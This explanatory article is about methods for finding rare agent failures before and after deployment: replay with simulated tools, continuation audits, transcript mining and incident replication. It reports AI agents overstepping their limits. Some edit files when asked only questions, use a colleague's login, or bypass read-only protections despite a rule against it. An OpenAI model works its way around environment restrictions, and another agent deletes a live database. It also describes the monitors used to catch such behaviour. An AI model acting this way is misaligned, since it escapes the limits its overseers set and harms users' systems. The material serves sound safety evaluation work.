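After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind expected to appear 20 times in a sample of that size has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they concluded with 95% confidence that none occurred in more than about one response in 35,000. This conclusion depends on the assumption about what the audit would notice, and a single retrospective discovery is weak evidence for that assumption.

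### Replaying agents without touching live systems

Engineers can regenerate a chat response from text alone, but to replay an agent's task they also need its tools. If they connect an unreleased invoice agent to the real payment service, it may make mistakes with real money. If they reuse the recorded tool replies, these may not fit the new agent's actions.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model play the tools. The researchers used about 120,000 trajectories from employees who had worked with its coding agent, chosen at random from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the originals, GPT-5.5 continued from the prefixes, and a copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four kinds of help:

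- the original trajectory, so that it could return the same result for the same call
- a copy of the codebase from the time of the conversation, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers then showed a judge the shared prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help. When the simulator had all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

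A realistic result can still be wrong, as when a simulated payment service loses track of a payment. In a better test of accuracy, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic and found misalignment rates close to those in real use. This supports the simulation in general, but the simulation could still be unreliable for a failure that depends on one record.

The original trajectory is especially useful because it records faults that nobody would think to simulate. If a payment timed out in the real run, the simulator can reproduce the timeout. Replaying faults works less well when the new agent takes different steps, for example by paying the invoices in another order.

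### What the latest turn leaves out

The main study regenerates one response per conversation, so everything before that response comes from the old model and its users. The new model never encounters its own earlier mistakes, and users never react to its responses. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But those experiments estimated how often models misbehave overall, and a rare failure that builds up over many turns would barely affect those rates.

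*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of requests that all involved the same code. For every model tested, the most common first failure in a chain was to carry out the new request but break something that had worked before. In 1,111 of 1,251 cases where an existing test broke, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had damaged its own work. One agent decided that there was no earlier design to preserve and broke what it had built for a previous request.

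If engineers replay only the latest request, the new agent starts from code the old agent wrote. They may then miss failures caused by how the new agent writes code and what it later forgets about that code.

For the invoice agent, what a replay can reveal depends on where the engineers cut the recorded run. They could regenerate all 200 steps from the single instruction that starts it. To generate fewer steps, they might start at step 150 instead, but by then the old agent has handled the timeout and the summary is in the history. A new agent that handles timeouts worse would therefore look as safe as the old one.

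### Failures too rare for the sample

A sample of one million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Researchers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of at least one example. If they need ten examples to notice a pattern, they would need about 160 million for the same chance. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

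Regenerating several responses to each prefix, like repeating a probe, doesn't help if no prefix contains the trigger. The OpenAI researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which has the same purpose as the statistical methods for forecasting rare failures. This too can only work for triggers that appear in old traffic. If only the new agent can issue refunds, no recorded conversation will show what it does with them.

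### Resuming a real session

Engineers can combine a real history with an invented continuation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), an auditor reads the first part of a real coding session, then plays the user and the tools from that point on. The auditor therefore doesn't have to invent a believable project.

The study used 100 public sessions with Claude Code, from 41 code repositories. A model chose where to cut each session so that the test would follow naturally. The auditor then steered the conversation towards one of three scenarios, in at most three exchanges with the tested model. Testing three models in three scenarios gave 900 audits. A judge read the whole transcript but counted only what the tested model did after the cut.

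In the first scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why the code is slow, and the agent should not change anything. Kimi K3 edited files in 31% of these audits, about twice the rate of the next-highest model. In the second, the agent's own login fails, but a colleague's is in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits. In the third, the agent needs to edit a read-only file. The models bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of audits.

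The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because an agent might reasonably take a read-only setting for a mistake. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the scenario with a written rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. The three models' results had been almost the same without the rule. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped making these changes completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits.

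The 31% rate in the questions-only scenario includes some harmless changes. A person who checked ten of the judge's verdicts disagreed with three, because the agent had only edited comments or documents. The judge was following its instructions, which counted any edit. In the scenario with the colleague's login, the rate is low partly because some agents never came across the login.

The audits looked realistic. When a judge compared them with other real sessions, it chose the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It chose the original sessions 43% of the time in the same comparison, and audits with the same scenarios but no real history 29% of the time. However, the test covered only ten of the 100 sessions, and the transcripts included the real first part, so the judge had less invented material to object to. The real histories also all came from Claude, while none of the tested models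 was a Claude model, so each was continuing another model's work.

Lim and Neo contrast their method with LURE, which replays a real session and adds a single new request. Adding one request is easier to repeat because every model gets the same history and wording. It is enough when the agent's next decision would reveal the failure. For instance, the engineers could take a real history with an unconfirmed payment and add "Please pay everything that is still open". A continuation audit can also let the payment fail, wait for the agent's response and then ask for something else. But the auditor's choices differ between audits, so a difference between two agents may come from the auditor.

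### Reading the runs that already exist

Replay takes computing time, whereas the firm already has the trajectories of past runs, but these are hard to read. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, which introduces a tool called Docent, notes that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Docent lets a user ask a question such as why an agent keeps failing a benchmark. A model reads the runs and writes a report that cites them. The user can then turn a finding into detailed instructions for a judge, which measures how common the behaviour is across the whole collection. An earlier method was to describe a behaviour, search for matching runs and group the results. Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends this as the main approach and suggests having a coding agent plan the analysis instead.

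*Gym-Anything* (2026) used a simpler procedure on 2,981 trajectories of agents that operate ordinary software. One model summarised each trajectory, and another read the summaries in mixed batches and listed recurring patterns. Login failures and unreachable services took up 23% of the steps in failed runs but 4% in successful ones, which suggests that some failures came more from the environment than from the agent.

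This procedure would probably miss the double payment. The summary of a 200-step run may leave out one timeout, as the agent's own summary did. The agent also reports success, so the run would be grouped with the successful ones unless a checker had counted the payments.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a social science method in which researchers build their categories from the data instead of starting with a list. Models read trajectories and revise the categories until further reading adds nothing new. Across six collections, the categories covered 73% to 91% of the failure modes that people had listed, and included others they had missed. The method can still stop before it reaches a rare failure mode, because a batch of trajectories that adds no new category is weak evidence that none remain, as the Good–Turing estimate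 shows.

A program that counts payments per invoice needs no model to read the runs, and could check all the firm's logged runs in a few minutes. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, using a program to search the logs for signs of a behaviour, such as an error followed by an identical call, and a model to read only the matches. With a budget of ten million tokens, this method found an average of 57 sessions with the behaviour, compared with 17 when the model read sessions directly. But someone must first name the behaviour, and it must leave a trace that a program can find.

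### A failure that appeared only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a failure that tests did not anticipate. OpenAI had given employees limited, monitored use of a model that could work on a problem alone for a very long time. Earlier models typically stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment. This one often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction to finish its task.

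OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. They could easily have missed it, since in one case the model worked for an hour before it found a way through, and a shorter test would have ended before the model did anything wrong.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

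OpenAI gives no figures for the replays, and it assessed its own fix. Still, the company had strong reason to look for such failures before the model was used, but found them only by monitoring its use. It has since added similar monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and says this monitoring takes significant computing power.

### Turning an incident into a probe

Suppose the firm discovers a double payment in its accounts. Running the same task again probably won't reproduce the error, because the agent may do things in a different order and the reply that went missing may arrive this time. The engineers therefore need to decide which parts of the run to hold fixed.

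The engineers can test a repair to the software around the model by keeping the model's responses fixed. *Chronicle* (2026) replays recorded responses at most points in a run and executes new code only at the points under test. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, a full replay made no calls to a model and gave the same result 20 times out of 20. The engineers could use this to confirm that an idempotency key blocks the second payment, but not to find out whether a new model would attempt one.

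Researchers can test a model's decision by fixing everything that came before it. Min and colleagues cut a trajectory just before the original agent's mistake and have a new model write the next message. Judges score that message against criteria for the behaviour being tested. The test ends there, so nobody has to rebuild the tools. They built 107 such benchmarks, with 4,125 test cases, from 252,557 sessions. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 cases, and both confirmed the original mistake in 84 of them.

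Nine recent models passed an average of 26.7% of these tests. They passed only 8.1% of those where the right response was to check something before going ahead, which is worrying for a firm whose agent should look up a payment before making it. But only 38% of the failed responses, or about 28% of all responses, repeated the mistake.

Ending after one message can also miss a check that comes later. Responses that began with a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, while other responses to the same situations passed 30.8%. Some of the models that wrote a list might have made the check on their next step.

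An incident report can also be wrong about the cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, therefore built two versions of each reported incident, one with the suspected cause and one without. In one case, a coding agent had deleted a company's live database, which the report attributed to tests that shared the database with the live site. Current models deleted the data in about half of the runs with the shared database, but in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary one.

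The researchers collected 253 reports and made 108 replications of 96 incidents, at an average of $3.28 each. They reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the suspected cause was absent. In most of the incidents, the agent overlooked an ordinary hazard and no attacker was involved.

The invoice engineers could build a similar pair of versions, one where the payment at step 60 went through but the reply was lost, and one where the payment failed. The agent sees the same timeout and summary in both, so it must look up the payment to do the right thing in both. The pair is a better probe than the first version alone, which an agent could pass by never paying anything.

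They should also run it many times, because Wang and colleagues calculate that even 30 runs without harm are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%.

### Why a suite of past incidents lags behind

Incidents make good probes because they are certain to be realistic, and current models still repeat many old mistakes in the replications. But a failure can enter the suite only after it has happened and someone has noticed it.

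For a rare failure, this can take longer than the agent is in use. Suppose the firm completes 50 runs a week and changes its model every 13 weeks. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 48% chance of occurring before the next change. If it does occur, the engineers will learn about it only if a supplier returns the money or an accountant finds the second payment.

The next model may also fail in ways that the last one could not. OpenAI's earlier models gave up, so no incident involving them would have led to a test for persistence. In ProbeAgent's results, too, different combinations of model and harness rarely shared a group of failures. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) supports turning failures into regression tests, but notes that, unlike conventional software, an agent in an open environment has no fixed list of code paths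 to work through.

Developers can make the lag worse by training on the incidents. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests derived from incidents also made it safer in use, which suggests the improvement carried over to some extent. After such training, however, passing the same tests is weaker evidence about other failures. The engineers could keep some incidents out of training and tuning, and use only those to judge whether the repair works more widely.
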